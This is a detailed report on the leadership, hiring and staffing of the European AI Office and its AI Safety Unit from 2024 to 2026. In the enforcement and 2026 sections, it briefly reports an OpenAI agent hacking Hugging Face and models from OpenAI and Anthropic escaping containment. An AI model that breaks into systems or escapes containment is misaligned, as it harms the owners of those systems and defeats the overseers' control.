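# Leadership of the European AI Office and its AI Safety Unit

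## The AI Office and its leadership posts

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. These rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Commission's official web page for the Office, *European AI Office*, also lists among its duties supporting the national authorities that apply the rest of the Act, and a good deal of work to speed up the use of AI in Europe.

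Three posts in the AI Office matter most for the oversight of advanced models. The Commission appointed Lucilla Sioli to head the Office in May 2024. In December 2025 it appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the AI Safety Unit, which deals with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. That post had been vacant for a year and a half. In the summer of 2026 the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, who is responsible for the scientific quality of the work, especially in testing. That post had been vacant for about two years.

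### A directorate inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, although its name suggests an independent body. The Commission created it before the AI Act became law, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the decision, which took effect on 21 February 2024. Article 1 places the Office in the administrative structure of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), and the Office works under that department's annual management plan. According to a footnote, it is also not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation, a category for bodies with cross-cutting tasks such as the Publications Office.

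In January 2024, Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* described a draft, obtained by the news site Euractiv, in which the Office had its own budget line and the extent of its autonomy was still under discussion. Under Article 8 of the final Decision, the Office's officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff or from redeployment within the department, and the rest of its funding comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital projects.

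Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the Office. So the Office can investigate a company and prepare the case, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

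Four people stand above the head of the AI Safety Unit, and three above the head of the Office. *EU Whoiswho* (2025), the official staff directory from the Publications Office of the EU, lists Sioli as director under Thomas Skordas, the Deputy Director-General in charge of three directorates, and Skordas under Roberto Viola, the Director-General, as of 16 November 2025. Viola has run DG CONNECT since 2015, according to *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, a mirrored Wikipedia article. Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, has been the responsible commissioner since December 2024. Breton had resigned that September, so the department's political head changed while two of the Office's leading posts were still empty.

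### Units, advisers and first heads

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the Office's internal structure, which took effect on 16 June. Most of it already existed. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) described the change as converting DG CONNECT's Directorate A, and Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, called it a restructuring of an existing unit. The Office has one director, and each of its five units is led by a head of unit, one rank lower. Kroet mistakenly wrote that a director would lead each of the five.

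Of the five original units, two deal mainly with the AI Act:

- Regulation and Compliance writes guidance and prepares the legal acts that put the AI Act into practice. The same team had drafted the Commission's original proposal for the law, according to CPDP's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker biography from a data-protection conference.
- AI Safety handles general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The other three units mostly fund, promote or coordinate. Excellence in AI and Robotics supports research and development. CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a copy of the Commission's press release, describes the remaining two. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination tracks investment, carries out the EU's AI strategy and supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. AI for Societal Good works with international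 partners on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The plan also includes two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs.

The day after the structure took effect, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named four heads of unit and reported two vacant posts, head of the AI Safety Unit and scientific adviser. An internal source told the agency not to expect either to be named until the summer. The table compares that first line-up with the directory of November 2025.

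| Unit | Head in June 2024 | Head in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Excellence in AI and Robotics | Cécile Huet | Cécile Huet |
| A2 AI Regulation and Compliance | Kilian Gross | Kilian Gross |
| A3 AI Safety | vacant | Lucilla Sioli (acting) |
| A4 AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Małgorzata Nikowska | Małgorzata Nikowska |
| A5 AI for Societal Good | Martin Bailey | Martin Bailey |
| A6 AI in Health and Life Sciences | not yet part of the Office | Saila Rinne |

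The sixth unit covers matters such as genomics and medical imaging data, according to the European Cancer Organisation's *Saila Rinne*. It was in place by about mid-2025, when data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* described the Office one year after its launch. The unit may date from a wider reshuffle of DG CONNECT on 1 July 2025, which Bertuzzi (2025) reported in advance in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*, but neither source links the unit to the reshuffle.

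Juha Heikkilä was the international adviser in November 2025. The directory for that month lists the post among the advisers of DG CONNECT as a whole, though the Commission's web page shows it as part of the Office. Somebody presumably held the post from the start, since Agence Europe found only two vacancies in June 2024. The November 2025 directory has no entry for a scientific adviser.

### Changes since late 2025

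The only clear change among the other heads of unit is Gross's promotion. On 26 November 2025 MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported, citing an official statement, that the Commission had promoted him to director for enabling and emerging technologies. He would lead Directorate C of DG CONNECT, which is outside the AI Office and until then had an acting director. The Commission had not yet set a starting date. The conference biography gives Gross two titles, head of unit A2 and Deputy Director of the AI Office. The directory lists only the first, so "deputy director" appears to be an additional role rather than a separate post in the Office's structure.

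Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that "a recent departure" would bring further changes in the Office's leadership. The freely available part of the article does not name the person who left, but it may have been Gross, judging by the timing and his rank.

The Commission's web page on the Office, in a version that mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026, still lists six units and two advisers. It does not name the unit heads, so it does not show who succeeded Gross at Regulation and Compliance or whether anyone took over the title of deputy director. Readers can check for later changes in the organisation chart dated 1 July 2026 on the department's own page, the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.

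### How the Commission fills such posts

Because the Office is a directorate, its managers get their jobs under the ordinary rules for EU civil servants, the Staff Regulations. Under Article 2, each institution decides who makes its appointments. In the Commission, this depends on the rank of the post.

Under the Commission's internal rules on senior officials, the commissioners appoint directors collectively, on a proposal from the commissioner in charge of personnel. Before they decide, a standing committee called the Consultative Committee on Appointments interviews candidates and draws up a shortlist, and the commissioner for the department meets those on it. Article 29(2) of the Staff Regulations lets the Commission fill director posts without the open competition that other officials must pass, so it can advertise them to outsiders but is not required to. Article 7 also allows it to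 move a serving official of the right grade to another post "in the interest of the service", in which case there may be no competition for the post. The Commission announces its top appointments itself, as in Agence Europe's *European Commission appoints new Principal Adviser and two new Deputy Directors-General* (2025).

The Director-General, in this case Viola, normally chooses heads of unit, who are middle managers. Under Article 29(1), the Commission must first consider its own officials, by transfer or promotion, and then officials of other EU institutions, before it turns to people who have passed a competition. Someone with no EU career can get such a post only if the Commission opens it to outside candidates, through a competition or a temporary contract. This makes it harder to find a head for a unit whose work requires knowledge of frontier models, since few career officials have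 built or tested one.

An adviser ranks between a director and most heads of unit in pay (the Staff Regulations put the post at grades AD 13 and AD 14) but need not manage anyone. The Commission did seek outside candidates for the Lead Scientific Adviser post, publishing a vacancy in November and December 2024. A senior official of the Office told Euronews (2025) that it received "dozens of applications". The Commission chose Abate, an Oxford professor, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

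The European Parliament has no say in these appointments. It questions candidates for commissioner and votes on the Commission as a whole, but it holds no hearings for directors, heads of unit or advisers and cannot block them. It would have a larger role if the AI Office were an agency like ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's management board picks the executive director, but its candidate must first answer questions before a committee of the Parliament. Members of the Parliament who dislike an appointment at the AI Office can do little more than write letters and put questions to Virkkunen.

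Article 27 of the Staff Regulations calls for recruitment on the broadest possible geographical basis and forbids reserving posts for nationals of any one country. In practice, governments watch the balance of nationalities closely. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* listed pressure for member state representation, along with low pay and slow procedures, among the reasons leadership posts stayed empty.

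### The dates that matter

A long vacancy matters more once there are rules to enforce, so these delays are best measured against the AI Act's timetable. When the Commission announced the structure in May 2024, Kroet expected the law in June and its rules on general-purpose models to apply from May 2025. The law entered into force slightly later, on 1 August 2024. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, when the Office had neither a permanent head of AI safety nor a scientific adviser. They require providers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

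For the first year, however, the Commission could not punish breaches of these duties. It gained this power on 2 August 2026. In an earlier reply, covered by Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said that companies would from then on have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the new powers came days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also shut a provider out of the EU market.

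Article 101 of the Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure in some press reports applies to the use of AI practices that the Act bans. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard.

### Who reported the appointments

The Commission has published its decisions but little about how it reached them. Most other information comes from a few specialist outlets, which often cite unnamed officials. MLex, a subscription service for regulatory news, followed the Office most closely, but only the opening lines of its articles are free to read. Its *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance*, for example, breaks off mid-sentence with an invitation to register. Contexte, a French policy outlet, also sells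 its reporting by subscription. Its main story on the AI Safety Unit reached other readers through Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), a column from a German publisher of professional briefings. Agence Europe is a Brussels news agency with a daily bulletin. Euronews, a broadcaster, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, write for a wider public. Transformer was the most openly critical of how the Office hired.

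## Lucilla Sioli as head of the AI Office

Lucilla Sioli was already DG CONNECT's director for AI when the Commission named her head of the AI Office on 29 May 2024. There is no public sign of a competition for the post, and the dates make one unlikely.

### The selection in spring 2024

In March 2024 a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the search for a head would start only after the AI Act's final approval. Kroet expected that approval in May, since the Parliament had passed the law on 13 March but the member states' governments still had to adopt it (*Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved*). The spokesperson said that until then units A1 and A2 of DG CONNECT would do the Office's work "with their current hierarchies". Both units were in Sioli's directorate, so she was in effect running the Office before it had a head. The Commission said only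 that its own procedures for management posts would apply to the selection.

Two names were already circulating. One was Sioli. The other was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who had led the Parliament's work on the Act together with the Italian Brando Benifei. Neither was a technologist: Sioli is an economist, and Tudorache is a lawyer and former interior minister. Tudorache was not standing in the European elections that June, which encouraged the speculation, but had not confirmed any plans. (Later reports linked him to a lower post, head of the AI Safety Unit.)

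By May the delay was drawing criticism. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* called the Office "understaffed and leaderless" and said it had a limited budget, slow hiring and 64 things to deliver. On 16 May Table.Media reported that the selection was not going as members of the European Parliament (MEPs) would like. Viola, the Director-General, would not discuss it. The following week EU officials told Euronews there might be no clarity until after the summer, because the commissioners first had to approve the department's restructuring. Kroet, in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, added that the elections of 6 to 9 June could delay this.

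The announcement came within days. Kroet wrote on 29 May that the Commission had moved faster than several people, including Sioli herself, had predicted. That seems a little unfair to Sioli. On 15 May, exactly two weeks before the announcement, she had told a business conference to expect an official communication "in the next couple of weeks".

The speed of the appointment is the best evidence of how the Commission made its choice. The member states adopted the AI Act on 21 May, eight days before the announcement. According to Kroet, the Commission had also said it would begin looking for candidates after the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Act was published there on 12 July, when Sioli had been in the post for almost a month. A full selection for a director, with a published vacancy, interviews and a shortlist, would hardly fit into eight days. More likely,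 the Commission turned Directorate A into the AI Office and kept its director, which the Commission's rules allow without a competition. It may still have considered other people informally.

### The question from three MEPs

On 11 April, while the post was still open, three MEPs from different political groups sent the Commission a written question about it. Kim van Sparrentak is a Dutch Green, Svenja Hahn a German liberal and Axel Voss a German Christian Democrat, and all three had helped to negotiate the Act. Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director of the European AI Office*, asked three things:

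1. What procedure would the Commission use to choose the candidate with the best credentials?
2. How would it attract top candidates with international expertise and leadership in AI?
3. Would the candidates be available for public hearings before the Parliament?

The MEPs cared about the post because the head of the Office would have a large influence on the Act's secondary legislation. That legislation would settle much of the detail, including the obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. They wanted an international expert with a proven record and a trusted reputation, who understood both the technology and its governance. They also wanted the head to be a good coordinator who could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts" and offer working conditions that would attract and keep talented staff.

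The MEPs' most ambitious request was for hearings, which an agency such as ENISA must accept by law but the Commission would have to grant voluntarily.

They filed the text as a priority question, which the Commission is supposed to answer within three weeks, in this case by early May. It is unclear what the Commission replied, or whether it met the deadline. Neither Euronews nor Digital Watch mentioned a reply in May, and Digital Watch described three MEPs as dissatisfied with the recruitment's transparency and progress. There is no sign that a hearing took place, and one would have been hard to arrange because the Parliament's last plenary session before the elections was in late April.

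### Sioli's career and the MEPs' profile

Sioli has worked for the Commission since 1997 and was director for AI and digital industry immediately before her appointment. She has two doctorates in economics, from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, according to IHI's biography, *Lucilla Sioli*. She sits on the governing board of IHI, a research partnership between the EU and the health industry. She has also worked on research and innovation programmes in digital technology, healthcare and other emerging technologies, according to AI Week's conference speaker page, *Lucilla Sioli*.

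Her current job covers far more than regulating advanced models. According to the IHI biography, it includes the AI Act, the EU's overall AI strategy, plans for computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry, international cooperation, research funding, and innovation in healthcare, robotics and manufacturing.

Set against the MEPs' profile, her record at the time of the appointment was strong on government and weak on technology.

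| What the MEPs wanted | What Sioli offered in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| International expert with a proven record and trusted reputation | 27 years in the Commission and a senior role in EU policy on AI; the biographies mention no job in AI outside it |
| Deep understanding of AI technology | Doctorates in economics; experience of managing AI research programmes, but no known technical work of her own |
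| Deep understanding of AI governance | Head of the directorate whose staff had drafted the AI Act |
| Strong coordination | Long experience of the Commission's procedures and of the Act's passage through the EU institutions |
| Firmness against lobbying | No clear public evidence either way |
| Ability to attract and keep staff | More than 500 applications during the recruitment of data scientists, by her own account, but most of the hiring still to come |

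The Commission planned an office of 140 people, and Kroet reported that it still had to recruit about 80 of them.

### Arguments for and against an insider

Van Sparrentak and colleagues made most of the case against an insider in their question, although they wrote it before the appointment and did not mention Sioli. An office that supervises OpenAI or Google has to judge technical claims by companies that know their own models much better than any regulator does. A director with a research background can challenge such claims directly, while a generalist depends on advice. An outsider with an international reputation might also have helped with recruitment, since good researchers like to work for people whose work they know. Without an open search, nobody can tell whether such a person would have taken the job at a Commission salary.

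The press coverage from that spring contains good reasons for appointing an insider, although it quotes nobody arguing outright for one. Digital Watch described an overworked staff with 64 tasks waiting, and the Office could not easily spare the months an outsider would have needed to arrive and learn the job. The Office should also operate in accordance with the Commission's internal processes, according to the decision that created it, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Somebody who has spent 27 years with those processes will probably get a budget approved or a legal act adopted faster than a newcomer. The MEPs themselves asked for strong coordination, where a career official has the advantage.

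On balance, the case for Sioli was reasonable, provided that other senior people supplied the technical knowledge. The Commission planned for a head of AI safety and a scientific adviser to do this, but both posts stayed empty for a long time, and Sioli became acting head of the AI Safety Unit. This put an economist with half a dozen other responsibilities formally in charge of the unit that evaluates the most capable models. The vacancies were more to blame for this than the choice of director, but they made a generalist much harder to justify. A similar dispute over insiders later arose about the scientific adviser.

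### The Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

Sioli has explained her approach mainly at conferences. In July 2024, a month into the job, she spoke at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest gatherings of AI researchers. The abstract of her talk, *View of AI from the European Commission* (Sioli, 2024), is general. It presents the AI Act as a guarantee of health, safety and fundamental rights that also gives businesses legal certainty, then discusses supercomputers and support for start-ups. It includes one short sentence on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

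A year later she addressed a workshop on technical AI governance at the same conference, with a different emphasis. The abstract of her talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, covers the tools of supervision: the Code of Practice, a tender to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, a network of evaluators, and the Scientific Panel, whose independent experts advise the Office. The difference probably reflects the timing and the audience more than a change of mind. In July 2024 the Act was not yet in force, whereas the second talk came two weeks before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply.

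Sioli's fullest public statement is an interview of 28 August 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The interviewer, Laura Caroli, had taken part in the negotiations on the AI Act. In the transcript, CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli stressed that the Commission had not written the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their obligations. The Commission had picked 17 independent experts to write it, and then endorsed the result together with the member states.

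Sioli sees the Code mainly as a way to make compliance easier to check. She compared it to a checklist that saves work for both the company and the officials in Brussels. She said signing also showed good faith and created "a certain trust that goes in both directions". More than 25 companies had signed by then, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

Caroli asked what would happen to companies that refused to sign, as Meta had done the month before. Sioli answered that they had the same legal duties and would have to demonstrate compliance another way. The Office would ask them more questions because its staff would have more information to work through. She insisted that there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about this. In her account, signing mainly reduces paperwork and speeds up discussions with the Office.

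She described enforcement in the same mild terms, as a dialogue in which the Office asks companies how they comply. She said little about fines, which the Commission could not yet impose. She pointed out that the rules at first covered only models placed on the European market after 2 August 2025, and that providers of older models had until the summer of 2027.

This approach is attractive to a new office with few staff, since cooperative companies hand over information that would otherwise take a long time to extract, but it relies on goodwill. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an unnamed official had complained about the larger providers. According to the official, they had been hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act requires, while some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

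### Safety and competitiveness

Sioli holds that Europe can regulate AI without giving up growth. She told CSIS that "there is no tradeoff between innovation and regulation", and called them "two sides of the same coin". She argues that people and businesses will use AI only if they trust it, and that rules create trust. She noted that at least three or four of the Office's six units work on policy and funding for innovation. She said the Office's general aim is to stimulate the development and use of AI in Europe.

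Sioli blamed the fragmented single market when asked whether regulation was holding Europe back. She said that national differences in employment rules and capital markets make it hard for European companies to grow, so most of the big platforms are American, and those platforms already had the data and cloud computing that AI needs. She added that Europe has fewer clusters of digital companies like Silicon Valley. She defended the Act's design by saying that it leaves about 90% of the AI market unregulated, exempts research and development, and replaces what might have been 27 national laws.

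The argument about fragmentation is more convincing than the others, because European markets were fragmented long before the AI Act. The 90% figure is less relevant to the companies that the AI Office supervises directly, because it refers to uses of AI, while every provider of a general-purpose model has at least some duties under the Act. As evidence that the Act does not frighten investors, Sioli cited 76 expressions of interest in "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. But governments will pay part of the cost of these centres, and the expressions of interest are not binding. They show that companies want subsidised computing power in Europe, which they might want under almost any law.

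Sioli was openly flexible on one point, whether to delay the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that could endanger safety or fundamental rights. Companies were asking for a delay because the technical standards were not ready. She said the Commission was still assessing this and would decide soon. It proposed a delay that November.

Sioli said little in the interview about the dangers of the most advanced models. The subject came up mainly when Caroli asked about China's plan for global AI governance. Sioli welcomed any inclusive dialogue, but argued that responsible AI should include data protection and copyright as well as preventing biological or nuclear harm. This idea of safety is broader than the one common among researchers who study catastrophic risk, and it fits the AI Act, which covers all of these concerns.

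### Relations with the United States

In the same interview, Caroli invited Sioli to respond to the American government, which was then describing Europe as overregulated. Sioli defended the Act without criticising Washington, called the two sides allies, and doubted that AI development should always be seen as a race.

Her main example of cooperation was the technical work of the international network of AI safety institutes, which had recently met in Canada and was still testing models jointly, for instance to see how they behave in different languages. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names, so the members were looking for a new name for the network. Sioli seemed untroubled by this. She said the members had different tasks but all wanted a better science of evaluation. Evaluation was a sensible place to look for common ground, since governments can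 agree on how to measure a model's abilities without agreeing on how to regulate it.

### Developments in 2026

The latest dated confirmation that Sioli heads the Office is from March 2026, in a copy of Wikipedia's article on the *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. There is no clear confirmation from the autumn, but there is no known report of a successor either. Sioli has made no known public statement on these questions in 2026, so any change since the interview has to be judged from the Office's actions and her superiors' statements.

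The Office began by asking questions, as Sioli had said it would. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, noted that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was not easy to answer.

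By November the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models had escaped containment. It wanted to know about every such case, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which also mentions the Office's first enforcement actions. A year earlier, Sioli had named both companies among the leading signatories of the Code. Signing may have made routine checks easier for them, but the Office still questioned them after the incidents.

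The tone towards Washington also became firmer, at least at the political level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a POLITICO report in which Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. This does not show that Sioli's own view has changed, because a commissioner can say such things more freely than a director can. Virkkunen also defended regulation with the same argument Sioli had given in 2025, that innovation depends on trust and good rules help to build it.

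## The head of the AI Safety Unit

The Commission set up the AI Safety Unit (A3) to supply the technical knowledge it needs to supervise companies such as OpenAI. It then left the unit without a permanent head for about 18 months, from 16 June 2024 until MLex reported an appointment on 19 December 2025.

### What the unit and its head do

The unit identifies systemic risks from general-purpose models and possible ways to reduce them, according to *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a summary of the 2024 plan by the law firm Soulier Avocats. It also oversees model testing. *European Union, AI Office*, a profile on the careers site 80,000 Hours, adds that the unit implements and enforces the part of the AI Act on general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2026 press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*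 gives examples of the risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July 2026, gives the most detailed description of the daily work. Technology specialists design and run tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it could be. They also follow new developments in the market and talk to companies. When the Office suspects a breach of the Act, they join lawyers and policy staff in a case team, sometimes together with national authorities. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles sanctions, so the Safety Unit mainly contributes technical evidence to a case.

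The head of the unit cannot impose penalties but, like any head of unit, assigns staff, sets priorities and decides what to send up to the director. Priorities matter a lot in a small team, and the head has to prepare choices about which providers and risks to focus on. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risks, without ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

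### The report about Dragoș Tudorache

On 13 June 2024, three days before the new structure took effect, Table.Media (2024) reported, citing Contexte, that Tudorache would become head of the unit. The choice was plausible because he had argued strongly for a European AI agency or office during the negotiations on the AI Act, and Euronews had already named him as a possible head of the whole Office.

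Four days after Contexte's report, Agence Europe wrote that the post was still vacant. No one was appointed that summer, and the job eventually went to someone other than Tudorache. There is no known denial from him or the Commission, and no known explanation. He may have turned the job down or failed to get it, or Contexte's sources may have mistaken a proposal for a decision.

The rules for former MEPs do not explain the outcome. The EU's Electoral Act of 1976 bars sitting MEPs from working as EU officials, so Tudorache could not have started before his term ended in mid-July. The Parliament also bars former members from lobbying it for six months, but that rule does not stop them from taking a job at the Commission. Tudorache had been a Commission official before he entered Romanian politics, which might have made a return easier. But three MEPs had just questioned how the Commission would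 choose the head of the Office, and giving a post in the same Office to a politician straight out of the Parliament could have raised more such questions.

### Eighteen months without a permanent head

The official directory shows that Sioli was acting head of the unit by November 2025. It is unclear when she took on the role or whether anyone held it before her. She also ran an entire directorate, so she probably left much of the unit's daily management to its senior staff.

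The unit hired good people in the meantime. Transformer named three of them:

- Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the policy institute RAND, was the unit's first staff member.
- Simon Möller came from Google.
- Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office as a whole in two hiring rounds in March and July 2024. At least two members of the Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts.

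The Office's main project in this period was organising work on the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. One of the Code's three chapters covers safety and security, the unit's own subject, and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Public accounts do not separate the unit's contribution from that of the rest of the Office, but its specialists were the obvious people to advise on this chapter. The chapter also had wider support among the sceptical companies than the full Code did. Soares noted that Elon Musk's X signed only this chapter.

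The vacancy did not stop the unit from recruiting, and the Code was finished before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. But a part-time head has less time to plan investigations, argue for more posts or build relationships with the companies, and the unit needed all of this before August 2026. There is no public evidence that any particular task failed because the post was empty.

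### Transformer's explanation of the hiring trouble

In autumn 2025, Transformer looked at why the Office was struggling to hire. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax for EU staff, while technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who has played a key role on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to attract people from private companies.

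Hiring was also slow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that it took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. He called the delay concerning, given the legal deadlines. His institute campaigns on AI risk and, as the article disclosed, donates to Transformer's publisher. This is a reason for some caution about his judgement of the Office's ambition, but less so about his account of how long hiring took.

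A third difficulty was the wish to balance the 27 nationalities, on top of the EU citizenship requirement. Baneth thought this balance was more likely an unspoken political preference than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the supply of European AI talent was very small to begin with. Many of the best people move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe tend to choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels.

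Transformer's comparison with AISI, which started in 2023, was unflattering to the EU.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2025 | More than 125 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical |
| Funding | €46.5 million ($55 million) | £100 million ($135 million) at the start |
| Pay | Fixed EU scales | Can exceed normal civil-service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
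| Legal powers | Enforces the AI Act | No equivalent law to enforce |

The gap in technical staff is probably even larger than the gap in the first row, because most AI Office staff work on funding, policy and law. AISI had about 90 technical workers, more than twice as many as the Safety Unit's entire staff a year later. The funding figures, which Transformer took from the think tank Center for Future Generations, are less comparable because they may cover different periods and tasks.

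AISI had an easier start. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the British government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Uuk pointed out that AISI's staff can concentrate on advanced models without having to regulate anyone, but he still found it hard to understand why the EU was "much less ambitious".

### Why a management post stayed empty

These explanations fit the technical jobs better than the post of head of unit. None of the people Transformer quoted addressed that post in particular.

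Pay and slow procedures only partly explain why the post stayed empty. Pay could have deterred a candidate from Google or Anthropic, but it is unlikely to have deterred a serving Commission official, because running a unit is a normal career step and heads of unit are on higher grades than most of the specialists they manage. If a selection takes several months, the Commission had time to complete two while the post was empty, and it could have moved an official into the post much faster.

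National balance is a more plausible explanation for the vacancy. There are few management posts, so governments are more likely to notice who gets them than who gets specialist jobs. But no known report links this vacancy to a dispute over nationality.

The shortage of talent would have mattered most if the Commission wanted a head who was also an expert on advanced AI. It would then have needed a manager with technical credentials and an EU passport who was willing to live in Brussels, and it would probably have had to open the post to outsiders.

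The Commission finally chose someone who already worked in DG CONNECT, so neither pay nor a shortage of European researchers can explain why he did not start a year earlier. The Commission may have spent the time looking for a technical leader and then settled for an experienced official. It may also have postponed the decision while the department dealt with a change of commissioner and a reshuffle. Either way, the delay seems to have resulted more from the Commission's own choices than from the job market.

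### Matthieu Delescluse

Bertuzzi reported on 19 December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse would be the new head of the unit, and said he had two decades of experience in digital policy. A month earlier, the directory from the Publications Office of the EU had listed him as acting head of another DG CONNECT unit, Research and Deployment Strategy and Programme Coordination. That unit reported directly to Skordas, the Deputy Director-General who also oversees the AI Office, so Delescluse would stay under the same senior manager.

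Judging by its name, Delescluse's previous unit planned and coordinated the department's research and deployment programmes. Such work is useful preparation for managing budgets, contracts and staff, but very different from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. He has no known record in AI research or model evaluation, and there is little public information about his posts before 2025.

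An experienced official was a more reasonable choice in December 2025 than he would have been in June 2024. By then the unit had specialists from Google and AISI who could judge a company's technical claims. It also needed someone who could get money and posts from the Commission and prepare legally sound cases. But the Office still had no lead scientific adviser to settle disagreements among the specialists about whether a model was dangerous.

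Bertuzzi did not attribute the news to an official announcement, and the Commission does not usually publicise the appointment of unit heads. Its press release of 31 July 2026 on the start of enforcement includes a paragraph on Abate's career but does not mention Delescluse. Delescluse has made no known public statement about the unit's work. This is normal for a middle manager in the Commission, but it means outsiders know very little about his priorities.

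### Staff numbers up to late 2026

The unit's size limits what any head can do. When the Commission presented the Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, a number the Office reached only about two years later. *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) implied that they would all be there when work began on 16 June 2024.

According to Transformer, the Office had more than 125 staff in the autumn of 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked about the Office's technical capacity after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Virkkunen replied in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in the Safety Unit, Agence Europe reported. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

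Journalists then published several slightly different counts around the start of enforcement, including one in a Cypriot news report, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

| Date | Whole AI Office | AI Safety Unit | Regulation and Compliance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | – | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 | – | Agence Europe |
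| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | – | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |
| Around 2 August 2026 | – | 71 in the two units together | (see left) | Politis |

Soares's figures are the most useful because they come from a Commission official and cover both enforcement units. The small differences could reflect departures or different ways of counting trainees and seconded staff. In any case, the Office was still about 15 people short of its target for the end of 2025.

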